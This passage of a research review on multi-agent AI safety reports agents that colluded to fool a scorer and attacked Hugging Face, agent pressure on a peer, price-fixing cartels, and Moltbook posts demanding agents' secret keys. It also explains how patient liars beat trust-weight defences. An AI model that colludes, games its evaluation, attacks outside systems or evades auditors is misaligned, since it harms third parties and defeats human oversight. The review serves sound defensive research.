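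The split into cheats, converts and whistleblowers appeared again in independent runs, so it wasn't a fluke. But every agent ran on the same model, and the exact share of agents in each group probably depends on the model and on how the contest worked.

### The message board at OpenAI

The second case began with a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026 and ended with an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the agents' part in this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

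OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. An estimated 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents given these tasks often began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents used the main message board that grew out of this. By July 13, they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

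These agents formed a coalition, which was collusive because it broke the rules of the test. Nobody had told them to collude. Most hoped to find out how to fool a scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer. Hugging Face itself was not their target.

The coalition was well organized. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it assigned often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work.

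Some agents went further and gave up their own chances of success for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin their tasks. One agent promised to run one, then tried to put it off. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in.

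That pressure is the closest either case comes to manipulation. But the agent used it to get a sacrifice from a member of the group, not to bring an honest agent into the attack. Agents seem to have needed little persuasion to join. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could give each agent several reasons. It labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

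The agents often knew that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that the attack was outside its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Objections also occasionally worked. When another agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to ask for access, a third vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

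No agent in the OpenAI attack alerted a human, and at most six considered it, whereas a quarter of the DeepMind swarm protested. The setup may have mattered, since the DeepMind agents had a feedback channel and a clear warning against cheating, while some OpenAI agents saw no way to report anything. The model may have mattered too, since the two groups ran on different ones. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents that would have protested may also never have reached the board.

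### Selection that looks like contagion

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, raises that possibility. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been easy to influence, because it justified what they were already doing. Anderson still thinks the group made its members' behavior worse, but says it isn't yet clear how strongly the behavior spread.

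This is a problem of selection. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 1,200 of them were inclined to cheat, and only those 1,200 found the board. If 58% of them would have attacked Hugging Face by themselves, given the means, then about 700 attack and the influence of other agents adds nothing. If only 5% would have attacked by themselves, that accounts for 60 agents, and the other 640 attacked because of the board. An observer would see 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 attackers in both cases.

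METR's findings, published after Anderson wrote, support the first half of the argument. The agents that found the board usually had impossible tasks and were already trying to cheat. They were also a small minority. If there were 20,000 agents in total, 6,000 to 8,000 would have had impossible tasks, so most agents with such tasks never used the main board.

Agents can also behave alike because of a common cause, without copying one another. A different board was running about five hours before the main one, and the agent that founded the main board didn't know about it. OpenAI had unknowingly erased a still earlier board on July 6, when it replaced the repository, and agents built new ones within days. Clark reports that in mid-June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The common cause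 may well be the agents' training. Anderson reports that OpenAI partly blames its practice of training agents to work under a coordinating agent, which may have taught them to defer to one another.

Selection explains which agents were on the board better than it explains what happened there on July 11. Before the attack began, 533 agents had already used the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined the attack. Because these same agents were there before and after, the change in their behaviour can't be due to a difference between agents that find boards and agents that don't.

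That morning, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, another reproduced it, and participation climbed from about 20% to over 90%. The agents may have joined because their peers did, or because the attack had become possible. An agent working alone might have done the same if given the method.

The board's early growth also doesn't look like snowballing. In the first three hours 53 agents posted, but only 23 new ones posted in the next three. Much of the later growth came when OpenAI launched new batches of agents on July 10 and 11. This is weak evidence against snowballing, because the number of agents that could find the board was also changing.

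An experiment in a closed environment, with an imitation target, could separate these causes. Researchers would wait until an agent was about to open the board and then assign it at random to one of three conditions:

- The agent finds an empty page.
- The agent finds a document with the same technical information, but no sign that other agents are using it.
- The agent finds the full board, with its messages, assignments and encouragement.

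All the agents would be equally inclined to look for a board, so selection would affect the three groups alike. If attacks were as common with the empty page as with the full board, the agents would have attacked without the board's contents. More attacks with the document than with the empty page would show the effect of knowing how to attack. A further increase with the full board would show the effect of the other agents, and only this effect should be called contagion. The investigators couldn't make this comparison because they analyzed only agents that had used the board.

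### Handing an agent someone else's bad plan

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports part of that experiment. It distinguishes between an agent that originates a harmful plan and one that adopts a plan from another agent. In its 20 scenarios, agents could take real actions inside a sandbox. In the normal version, the agent had ordinary work to do. In another, it received a direct request for something harmful. In the most important version, it received unfinished work that was already heading towards the same harmful action and was told to continue.

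The agents did something harmful 0–5% of the time on normal tasks, depending on the model, and 40–95% of the time when they took over the unfinished work. The researchers decided which agents saw the bad plan, so selection can't explain the gap. The unfinished work also led to harm 5 to 45 percentage points more often than the direct request did, so obedience can't be the whole explanation.

An agent that almost never starts trouble may still join in readily when another agent starts it, and this matters much more in a large group. Suppose one agent in 10,000 comes up with a harmful plan by itself. A developer that tests 100 agents has a 1% chance of seeing this. In a deployment of 20,000, the chance that at least one agent does it is about 86%, and all the others can then see the plan on a shared board.

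The experiment measures something narrower than contagion, though. The agents received the bad plan as work already under way, with reasoning and a pending action. They probably give that more weight than a stranger's message on a board, which they can ignore. The researchers generated the plans with a model they had modified to behave badly, so real agents might pass on milder ones. The agents also had nobody to pass the plan on to, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated a cascade. With 20 scenarios, a rate of 5% can mean a single harmful result.

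The researchers also examined how seemingly isolated agents might communicate. In the default setup of one public evaluation tool, a program in one agent's container could read data from another's. This shows that a channel can exist without anyone planning it, but not that an agent would find it, because the researchers supplied the address. They treat such a channel as one possible explanation of how so many agents at OpenAI ended up on the same board. Alternatively, the agents' tasks may have contained common information, or the agents may have found the board independently.

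### When size alone changes the outcome

A group can also adopt behaviour that none of its members would choose alone, even without a bad plan to copy. Flint et al. studied this with a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. The agents remember their last five encounters. They have no instruction to agree as a group, but nearly every group eventually settles on a single word.

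Calling a language model for every choice in a large group would have been too expensive, so the researchers measured how likely a model was to pick each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words, and checked that the results closely matched games played by the models themselves.

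Besides amplifying preferences that single agents already had, groups could create new ones. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of GPT-4o agents tended to settle on "African", and did so more reliably the larger they were:

| Number of agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Groups could even reverse a preference. A single agent running Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay".

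Agents that start out neutral can still form a biased group. Once an agent has some history, its choice depends on what it remembers, and it may react slightly more strongly to one word than to the other. Suppose an agent whose memory contains both words equally picks "African" 52% of the time. In a group of three, chance can fill every memory with the same word before that slight preference matters. In a group of 1,000, the chance variations cancel out, and the preference keeps moving the group toward "African".

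A developer that tested three agents would therefore see something close to a coin toss and could easily miss an outcome that is certain in a group of 1,000. No fixed number of agents is safe to test with, because the group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

None of this involved manipulation. The agents exchanged single words, none had a goal for the group, and none started the drift. Flint et al. use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what the group does and what its members prefer, which may be harmless. All the agents in a group were copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. When the researchers let agents add short explanations of their choices, larger groups were again more biased than smaller ones, but the researchers haven't yet determined whether preferences also reverse in that version.

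The naming game suggests that a large group may also move in one direction because its agents share a slight tendency that repeated contact magnifies, without any one agent leading the others astray. It is not known whether cheating grows with group size in this way. Paglieri and colleagues could run their contest with 10, 30 and 100 agents, increase the number of problems in proportion, and plant the same false proof in the library each time. A larger swarm is more likely to include an agent that finds an exploit, and planting one would remove that difference. If the share of agents that took up the exploit still rose with the size of the swarm, size itself would be adding to the spread.

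## What protects a group of agents, and at what cost?

One way to protect agents from a liar is to make them less trusting, but they may then also dismiss an honest colleague who knows something the others don't. In August 2026, Anthropic described two experiments, one on resisting a liar and one on listening to an honest colleague.

In the first, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

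In the second experiment, four agents discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. The facts they all had favored the wrong option, but other facts, held by individual agents, should have led the group to the right one. Across 400 episodes per model, the right option won a majority in about 85% of the groups running Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% of the groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents each tossed a coin, the right option would get three or more votes 31% of the time, so most models gained little or nothing from the discussion.

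Anthropic concludes that making agents either more or less skeptical would fix one failure and worsen the other. That is plausible, but neither experiment tests it directly. A direct test would involve making the same model more skeptical and measuring its performance on both tasks. Groups can also fail the second task because the agent with the decisive fact never mentions it, which has nothing to do with distrust.

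Mythos 5 did well on both tasks, so the trade-off isn't absolute. One way for an agent to avoid it is to become suspicious only when a scout contradicts facts that other scouts have seen, as a liar does. The agent can then catch the liar and still listen to an honest dissenter, who may contradict only the conclusion that the others have drawn.

In Friedkin and Johnsen's averaging model, lowering agents' susceptibility weakens the influence of true and false claims equally. If the other agents have a susceptibility of 0.8, a liar at the center of a star network moves them 80% of the way to a falsehood, and an honest agent in the same position moves them 80% of the way to the truth. Lowering susceptibility to 0.3 reduces both figures to 30%. The equation doesn't include who is right, so a better defense needs some information about the speaker or the claim.

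### Weighting agents by their record

Abedini and colleagues tested a defense that uses information about the speaker. The system's owner asks some questions whose answers it already knows, and scores each agent's answer before that agent hears from the others. It then attaches a trust weight to the agent's messages. The other agents have instructions to follow the more trusted side, even if it is outnumbered.

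In the warm-up version, the owner sets each agent's weight after ten questions and never changes it. The weight is the square of the agent's accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64. In the second version, every agent's weight starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the weights on a random 20% of the real questions. A third version combines the two.

The researchers also tested a patient attacker, which answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts lying afterwards. The table shows how often the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one:

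| Model | No defense | Warm-up | Random checks | Warm-up, patient attacker | Warm-up and checks, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

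The warm-up worked for every model against an attacker that lies from the start. Random checks alone helped four of the five but made MiniMax M2.5 slightly worse. Against the patient attacker, the warm-up was much worse than no defense. GPT-OSS-120B was the hardest model to mislead without a defense and the easiest once the attacker had earned a high weight, probably because it was instructed to follow the weights instead of its own judgment.

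The combined version, which Abedini and colleagues call an effective countermeasure, undid most of the damage from the frozen weights. But for three of the five models, a patient attacker still succeeded more often than with no defense. This was a worst case, since the attacker knew exactly when the warm-up took place.

Trusting agents with good records can backfire. Suppose an agent asks five colleagues questions with two possible answers and weights each colleague by the square of its past accuracy. Four are honest, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The fifth is a liar that knows every answer. In a warm-up of ten questions, each honest colleague gets six right and receives a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, while the liar gets all ten right and receives a weight of 1. After the warm-up, the liar always supports the wrong answer.

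If every vote counted equally, the right answer would win whenever at least three of the four honest colleagues chose it, which happens 48% of the time. With the trust weights, three aren't enough, because their combined weight is 1.08, while the liar and the fourth colleague have 1 + 0.36 = 1.36. All four must be right, which happens 13% of the time. If the liar had lied throughout the warm-up instead, its weight would be 0 and the right answer would win 65% of the time, assuming the agent settles ties with a coin toss.

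Later checks reduce the damage. Suppose the owner checks one question in five and cuts the liar's weight by 40% for each lie it finds. (The rule in the experiment is more gradual.) On average, the first check comes at the fifth question and lowers the liar's weight to 0.6, so three honest colleagues can outvote it again. But a liar that cares about only a few decisions can tell the truth the rest of the time. If it lies on one question in a hundred, the checks miss four out of five lies, and its honest answers rebuild its weight between lies.

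This defense also has drawbacks when nobody is lying. It needs an owner that everyone accepts and a supply of questions with known answers, which an open market may not have. It also reduces the influence of honest agents with mediocre records, even when one of them has the fact the others lack.

A good record can even make cheating more tempting. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose reputation brings it business. If it handles work worth v, it can earn an honest fee of f per unit, or steal a share θ and pay κ to re-enter the market afterwards. Ignoring the cost of doing good work, stealing beats honesty in the current period by

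(θ − f)v − κ

If θ is 0.6, f is 0.05 and κ is 20, an agent that handles 30 units would be 3.5 worse off by stealing. Once its reputation brings in 100 units, it would gain 35 by stealing. Stealing would also lose it the future income its reputation would have earned, so it may still stay honest, but only if that loss is greater than 35.

### Checking claims and private messages

Agents that can check a claim directly don't need to decide whom to trust. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1-mini agents in their meeting-scheduling task, where adversaries spread false claims that a colleague was away, by giving every agent a tamper-proof record of the colleague's true availability. Agents accepted the false claim in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none with it. The record itself made the difference, since the adversaries sent about as many messages and reached about as many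 agents in both conditions.

Finding none in 40 cases is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. The test was also easier than most real work because the agents had the record in front of them. In deployment, they would probably have to decide to look it up, which takes time, and an agent under pressure may skip that step.

This defense doesn't penalize dissent, because an honest agent that disagrees with all its colleagues can win the argument by pointing to the record. But a record helps only with facts that somebody has written down, so it doesn't help catch a colluder that lies about its own costs or back up a dissenter that is the only source of the decisive fact. A false entry also does more harm than a false message, because agents have been told to rely on the record. In DeepMind's mathematics swarm, the shared library was full of proofs that the grader had wrongly accepted.

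Nakamura and colleagues also tested an auditor on agents instructed to collude. The auditor, which used the same GPT-5.4-mini model as the agents, read the private channel in the Jira task. Whenever it found agents coordinating there, it reported them on the public board. Over 40 paired runs, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.71 to 6.06, so the auditor very probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

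The auditor could do so well because it is instructed to flag any private agreement about who will take or leave which task, whether or not the agreement affects anyone else. That rule would catch a plot to take the best tickets, but it would also flag two engineers trying to avoid duplicate work. All the pairs in this test were instructed to collude, so the test can't measure the false-alarm rate.

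False alarms matter most where collusion is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 private conversations are collusive, and an auditor flags 9 of them along with 20% of the honest ones. It will accuse the participants in 198 honest conversations, and only about 4% of its reports will be correct. Agents that learn from these accusations may stop coordinating in private even when it would help the team. The researchers could measure this harm by adding the auditor to runs without collusive instructions and checking whether the team's score falls.

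### Changing who hears whom

A group can also limit a liar's influence through the way its agents are connected, since a liar does the most damage at the center of a star network. When Abedini and colleagues increased the group from four to eight agents, still with one attacker, attacks generally became less successful, though the larger group helped less when the attacker was at the center.

Extra links and extra agents both cost money. A star of 100 agents has 99 links, while a fully connected group has 4,950, and each agent has to read everything that arrives through its links. A cheaper compromise might be to give each agent a few links that bypass the center. Nakamura and colleagues recommend preserving such routes so that agents can check a claim with an agent other than the one that made it.

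Stopping a cartel usually calls for fewer channels instead. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) compares the measures people use against cartels with ones that might work on agents, but doesn't test any of them. In one of its examples, the European Commission suspected container shipping companies of signaling future price rises through public announcements. It imposed no fine, but the companies had to stop publishing price intentions that didn't bind them.

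A similar remedy might work in Anthropic's pricing game, where sellers matched one another's prices through a public board. Buyers would still see every price, but sellers would see only an average from several rounds earlier. A seller could then undercut the others without their noticing immediately, which makes a cartel harder to maintain.

Idowu and colleagues also suggest mixing models from different developers, bringing in newcomers, and giving agents pseudonyms that change over time. They cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which having more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models.

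But some of these measures interfere with other defenses. Changing pseudonyms would stop two colluders from finding each other again, but would also erase the records that trust weights depend on. Closing private channels can leave an agent with no safe way to report a cartel, as Idowu and colleagues warn. This second conflict deserves particular attention because the designer may not notice the missing reports.

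A group can also add an agent that argues the opposite case. In the experiments with two persuaders on a simulated social network, agents moved towards whichever persuader they had seen more of, so an opponent would need about as much reach as the liar. Abedini and colleagues tried a related defence, making the honest agents more persuasive. Of the changes they made to the honest agents' characters, this gave the most consistent protection, although Ministral 3 14B remained highly vulnerable.

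An opponent can also make a group swing back and forth. Suppose two persuaders take turns speaking, one for a position of 1 and the other for 0, and a listener moves 80% of the way towards whoever spoke last. Its opinion eventually alternates between 0.83 and 0.17, so the decision depends on when the vote takes place. If the listener moves only 10% of the way, its opinion alternates between 0.53 and 0.47. Slower listeners are steadier but take longer to accept a correction.

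An agent whose job is to disagree pulls the group back towards the truth when it opposes a liar, but it gives the group another reason to ignore the evidence when it opposes an honest dissenter. An agent whose job is to ask each colleague for facts that nobody has mentioned might be safer.

### Fines, restrictions and exclusion

None of these defenses involves punishment, which competition authorities rely on heavily. A long-running cartel of truck makers, for instance, led to European Commission fines totalling €2.93 billion in 2016. Idowu and colleagues describe three equivalents for agents. A platform can reduce an agent's reward, take away tools or channels, or exclude it from valuable work, temporarily at first and then permanently.

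The less often a monitor catches collusion, the larger the fine must be to deter it. If collusion earns an agent 10 points and the monitor catches it a quarter of the time, the fine must exceed 40 points to make collusion unprofitable on average. If the same monitor wrongly convicts 5% of honest agents, a 40-point fine means that honest agents lose an average of 2 points each. Agents may then avoid any cooperation that could look suspicious, which Idowu and colleagues call a chilling effect.

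*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test of enforced penalties on language models. Pairs of agents acted as sellers and repeatedly chose how much of several products to supply, with prices falling as supply rose. Sellers in this kind of market can collude by dividing the products between them. The researchers compared markets with no rules against collusion, markets where the agents' instructions banned it, and markets with published rules and penalties. In the last case, one program looked for signs of collusion in the market results, and another applied the penalties.

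Each arrangement had 90 runs across six combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules and 5.6% of those with enforced penalties. The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement, so telling agents not to collude is a weak defense when they benefit from colluding.

Publishing the rules may have mattered as much as the penalties. In Cahyono's experiment with colluding checkers, an unexplained 10-point penalty had no reliable effect. The two experiments differ too much to settle this, but researchers could settle it by running the same market with published and unpublished penalties.

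The success of enforcement also depends on what the program counts as collusion. It looks for signs such as specialization, but two honest sellers may also specialize if each is better at making one product. Colluders could also learn to share their profits in ways that the program doesn't measure. The researchers' own score could miss this too, because it relies on the same kind of market signs.

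### Rewarding informers

Cartels are hard to observe from outside, so many authorities offer immunity to the first member that confesses. The offer works by making members doubt one another. In the truck case, the manufacturer MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

Suppose two agents each earn 10 points from a cartel and 4 from honest competition. An agent that reports the cartel keeps 4 points, while one that stays silent when its partner reports loses 40. If p is the chance that the partner reports, staying silent earns an average of 10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p points. This is better than reporting only if p is below 0.12. If each agent were 85% sure that the other would stay silent, both would still do better by reporting, and the cartel would end.

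This logic depends on the partners deciding separately. Two copies of a model with the same information will often make the same choice, so they may both confess or both stay silent. An offer that works on most mixed pairs might therefore have no effect on some pairs of copies.

Immunity also depends on the members knowing that they are colluding. Sellers that separately settled on the same high price have no agreement to confess. Other sellers may abuse the offer of immunity by taking turns to collude and report, and a cartel that remembers who informed can exclude that agent later. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal to counter such retaliation among pricing programs. It guarantees extra revenue to the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. If the guarantee is convincing, prices fall immediately and nobody has to pay it.

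Agents outside the cartel can also be whistleblowers. A platform could offer a bounty to any agent that exposes collusion, or use observers that do no other work. But a bounty rewards false accusations too, unless someone can check them. Suppose an agent gains 10 points for a confirmed report and loses points for a rejected one. If the platform confirms 60% of honest reports and 10% of false ones, any penalty between about 1.1 and 15 points lets honest agents gain on average and makes liars lose. If it confirms only 30% of honest reports and 20% of false ones, the penalty must be between 2.5 and about 4.3 points.

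Good checking therefore matters more than generous rewards. Checking is hard with agents because an agent may offer only its own summary of what happened, while a person can hand over emails. Complete message logs would help, provided the agents can't edit them.

Like the honest dissenter in Anthropic's second experiment, a whistleblower knows something that others don't, and what it says contradicts the apparent consensus. Someone has to read its report and be able to believe one agent over many. A quarter of the agents in the DeepMind swarm raised the alarm, but nobody was reading the feedback channel.

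### When the offender can start again

A fine deters a company because the company that pays it also makes the next decision. A sanctioned agent may not exist long enough to make another decision. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that responds to a sanction on "Model A" by deploying "Model A.1", which is 1% different and has no record of sanctions. There is no accepted rule for when a modified agent becomes a new one.

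The effect of a sanction depends on whether it is part of an agent's training or only in its memory. A penalty in training may change how later copies behave, but a restart erases a penalty that exists only in memory. Restarts can also help by erasing collusion, as happened when Cahyono wiped the memories of the colluding checkers. The platform's owner may therefore want to restart an offending agent to break up a coalition, while a dishonest operator may want to do so to escape the agent's record.

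Trust weights have the same loophole. In the version with random checks, every agent starts at 0.5, so a liar whose weight has dropped to 0.1 gains by coming back under a new name. Starting newcomers near zero would close the loophole, but honest newcomers, who often have information the group lacks, would then have little influence.

A deposit avoids some of these problems, because the platform can seize it without knowing who is behind the agent. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, the agent deposits a share s of the value it handles and loses it if it cheats. If a is the cost of tying up each unit of the deposit, the gain from stealing in the current period becomes

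[θ − f − s(1 − a)]v − κ

With the earlier numbers (100 units of business and *a* = 0.02), the deposit must be about 36% of the value handled to remove that gain, or about 56% if re-entry costs nothing. Tying up the money costs an honest agent 14% of its fee in the first case and 22% in the second, so honest agents pay more when identities are cheap. Agents with little money may be unable to take part, and the platform still has to prove that an agent cheated before seizing its deposit.

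Another approach is to hold the operator responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes arrangements in which agents inherit their creator's reputation, so an operator can't escape a bad reputation by creating more agents. It also discusses non-transferable identities and whether a sanctioned operator should be able to create new agents at all. This approach penalizes someone who can't be copied and who can change how the agents work. But it also penalizes careful operators whose agents colluded without instructions, and it requires platforms to know who runs each agent, which many open systems don't.

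If a platform suspends one of 1,000 identical agents, the other 999 can carry on as before. Agents with the same model, instructions and tools tend to act alike, so one offense is evidence of what the others would do in the same situation. Suspending all 1,000 is therefore a precaution, like recalling a car model with faulty brakes, though it would be unjust to do the same to 1,000 people when most had done nothing wrong. The suspension should last until the developer has found and fixed the fault. During that time, it also prevents the honest work that the other 999 would have done.

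## What do the experiments imply for agents already in use?

Most of the experiments used copies of one model working for a single owner, let them choose from a short list of actions, and ended after a few rounds. Agents already in use may come from several developers, work for rival owners, remember earlier jobs, and run code on the open internet, where they often can't tell who is behind an account. Any of these differences could change how easily coalitions form and how far manipulation spreads.

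### Mixed models

Sellers running on different models might collude less, because each would find its rivals harder to predict. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this by having cheap models from four developers set prices in a market of four sellers for 200 rounds. The sellers couldn't communicate, but each saw everyone's prices from the previous 20 rounds. Each unit cost a seller 1.00. Competition would push the price to about 1.33, while a cartel of all four would earn the most at about 2.05.

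Lee measured how much of the gap between competitive and cartel profits the sellers captured. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79%, four of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72%, and four of DeepSeek's model 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none of it, but buyers didn't benefit, because the sellers' prices drifted above the price that would maximize a cartel's profits.

On average, mixed markets were not reliably less collusive than unmixed ones. Only the mixture with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the unmixed average. Which models took part mattered more than whether they differed. Gemini opened with the highest prices and tended to pull the market's prices up, while Claude lowered its prices when its rivals did.

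Real sellers differ in patience as well as in the models they run, and differences in patience seem to help buyers more. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient sellers running models of different sizes reached +21% on the paper's measure of collusion, while a patient seller paired with a short-sighted one reached +10%. The figure was +36% with three patient sellers, +11% with four and +3% with five. A market with many sellers who plan over different periods should therefore see less collusion than a laboratory duopoly.

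Mixing models may do more to prevent cascades. In the experiments by Abedini and colleagues, a stubborn liar succeeded about five times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. Suppose a false claim must pass through two agents in turn, and a gullible agent accepts it 50% of the time and a resistant one 10%. The claim gets through two gullible agents 25% of the time, one of each 5%, and two resistant agents 1%. Mixing therefore helps a group of gullible agents but makes a group of resistant ones easier to deceive.

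### Lasting memory and separate owners

*The Memory Curse* (2026) found that longer histories often eroded cooperation in repeated social dilemmas. Hishiki and Arita (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, found the same effect when agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash played a Prisoner's Dilemma. As memory grew longer, stable clusters of cooperators gave way to clusters that formed and collapsed, and then to scattered defection. The agents also interpreted their memories more negatively. The collapse was much milder when the researchers didn't assign the agents personalities.

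Memory kept the checkers colluding in Cahyono's experiment, although lasting memory might be expected to break up a coalition too, since its members rely on cooperation. The effect may depend on what the agents remember. A history of betrayals gives an agent reasons to defect, but the checkers remembered a shortcut that had earned them points.

Removing the right part of that memory is difficult. After the reward stopped, Cahyono deleted the agents' past conversations. This ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna and cut it to 45% of rounds for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but left it at 100% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When only the agents' private notes were deleted, the three models still colluded in 66%, 90% and 100% of rounds, respectively. An operator who clears one kind of record can't assume that the collusion has stopped.

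Separate ownership should make an established coalition more durable. A laboratory can erase every agent's memory at once, but two companies whose agents collude can each reset only their own. When Cahyono replaced one colluder and kept the reward, collusion usually returned. It is unclear whether separate ownership makes coalitions less likely to form, because rival owners want different things but can still profit from a cartel.

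### Moltbook

The largest public group of agents with separate owners is on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, while people are supposed only to watch. But people write the files that set each agent's beliefs and posting habits, as 10a Labs (2026) points out in *When Agents Talk*, and they can also post through an agent's account.

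Manipulation was common from the start. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, used a language model to label 44,411 posts from the first few days, and it classed 6.7% as manipulative and 1.4% as malicious. One malicious post posed as a system alert and gave agents ten minutes to publish their secret keys. Among 228,684 posts from a longer period, 10a Labs found 12.9% manipulative and 1.5% malicious. In both studies the malicious figure is more reliable, because the manipulative category can also include ordinary rhetoric, and 10a Labs' reviewers disagreed with the classifier most often about that category. Both studies also counted attempts, and an agent that read the false alert may have ignored it. Jiang and colleagues noticed that posts openly asking agents to run a command drew mostly downvotes.

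Many accounts also appeared to act together. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) counted an episode of coordination whenever enough agents commented or voted on the same item within a short time. Over 98% of episodes lasted less than a day. Posts that received such a burst later appeared in the site's feeds about 3.4 times as much as similar posts that didn't. Coordination may have increased their exposure, or interesting posts may have attracted both a quick crowd and a good place in the feed. Fans who arrive together also count as coordinated, and the researchers don't treat their labels as proof of a campaign.

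Much of the apparent coordination came from people. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments and posted almost all of theirs on one day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one operator ran all four with a script, though their comments varied enough to leave some doubt.

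Li also estimated how much humans directed the site's agents. Many of the agents start up on a fixed schedule, so steady gaps between posts suggest that an agent is running by itself. Each account's score is the standard deviation of its gaps divided by their average. An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.18, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores 1.3. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li calls autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li calls human-influenced. None of six widely reported phenomena, including a mock religion about crustaceans, started with a clearly autonomous agent.

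The 54.8% is a rough estimate, because a faulty server can make an agent post irregularly without any human involvement, and a person can script many agents to post on a regular schedule. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, which fits with people directing them. But Li attributes a later rise in regular posting to scheduled agents that needed no manual reset and returned before people did. The two explanations contradict each other. The timing and volume of the four busy accounts' activity are stronger evidence of human direction.

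Agents on Moltbook talked to each other too little to produce the long cascades seen in some simulations. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 148,000 agents for a month and found that about two-thirds of posts received no comments and only 2.9% of pairs of agents commented on each other's posts. A claim on Moltbook would have had to spread mainly through the feed, where Li found that 86% of first contacts between agents began with a new post.

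Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments were hostile under posts that attacked another agent, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Hostility may have spread from the posts to the comments, but a divisive topic could also have produced both, so the comparison doesn't establish contagion. They also found that 71% of agents strayed further from their stated interests after their most popular post. Agents drifted from those interests over time anyway, which explains some of the change. If approval causes the rest, a small group of coordinated voters could steer an agent without messaging it.

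Moltbook is therefore good evidence that people use agents to manipulate a large audience, but weak evidence that agents with different owners form coalitions by themselves. A person could have arranged much of what looked like an alliance.

### One agent with several names

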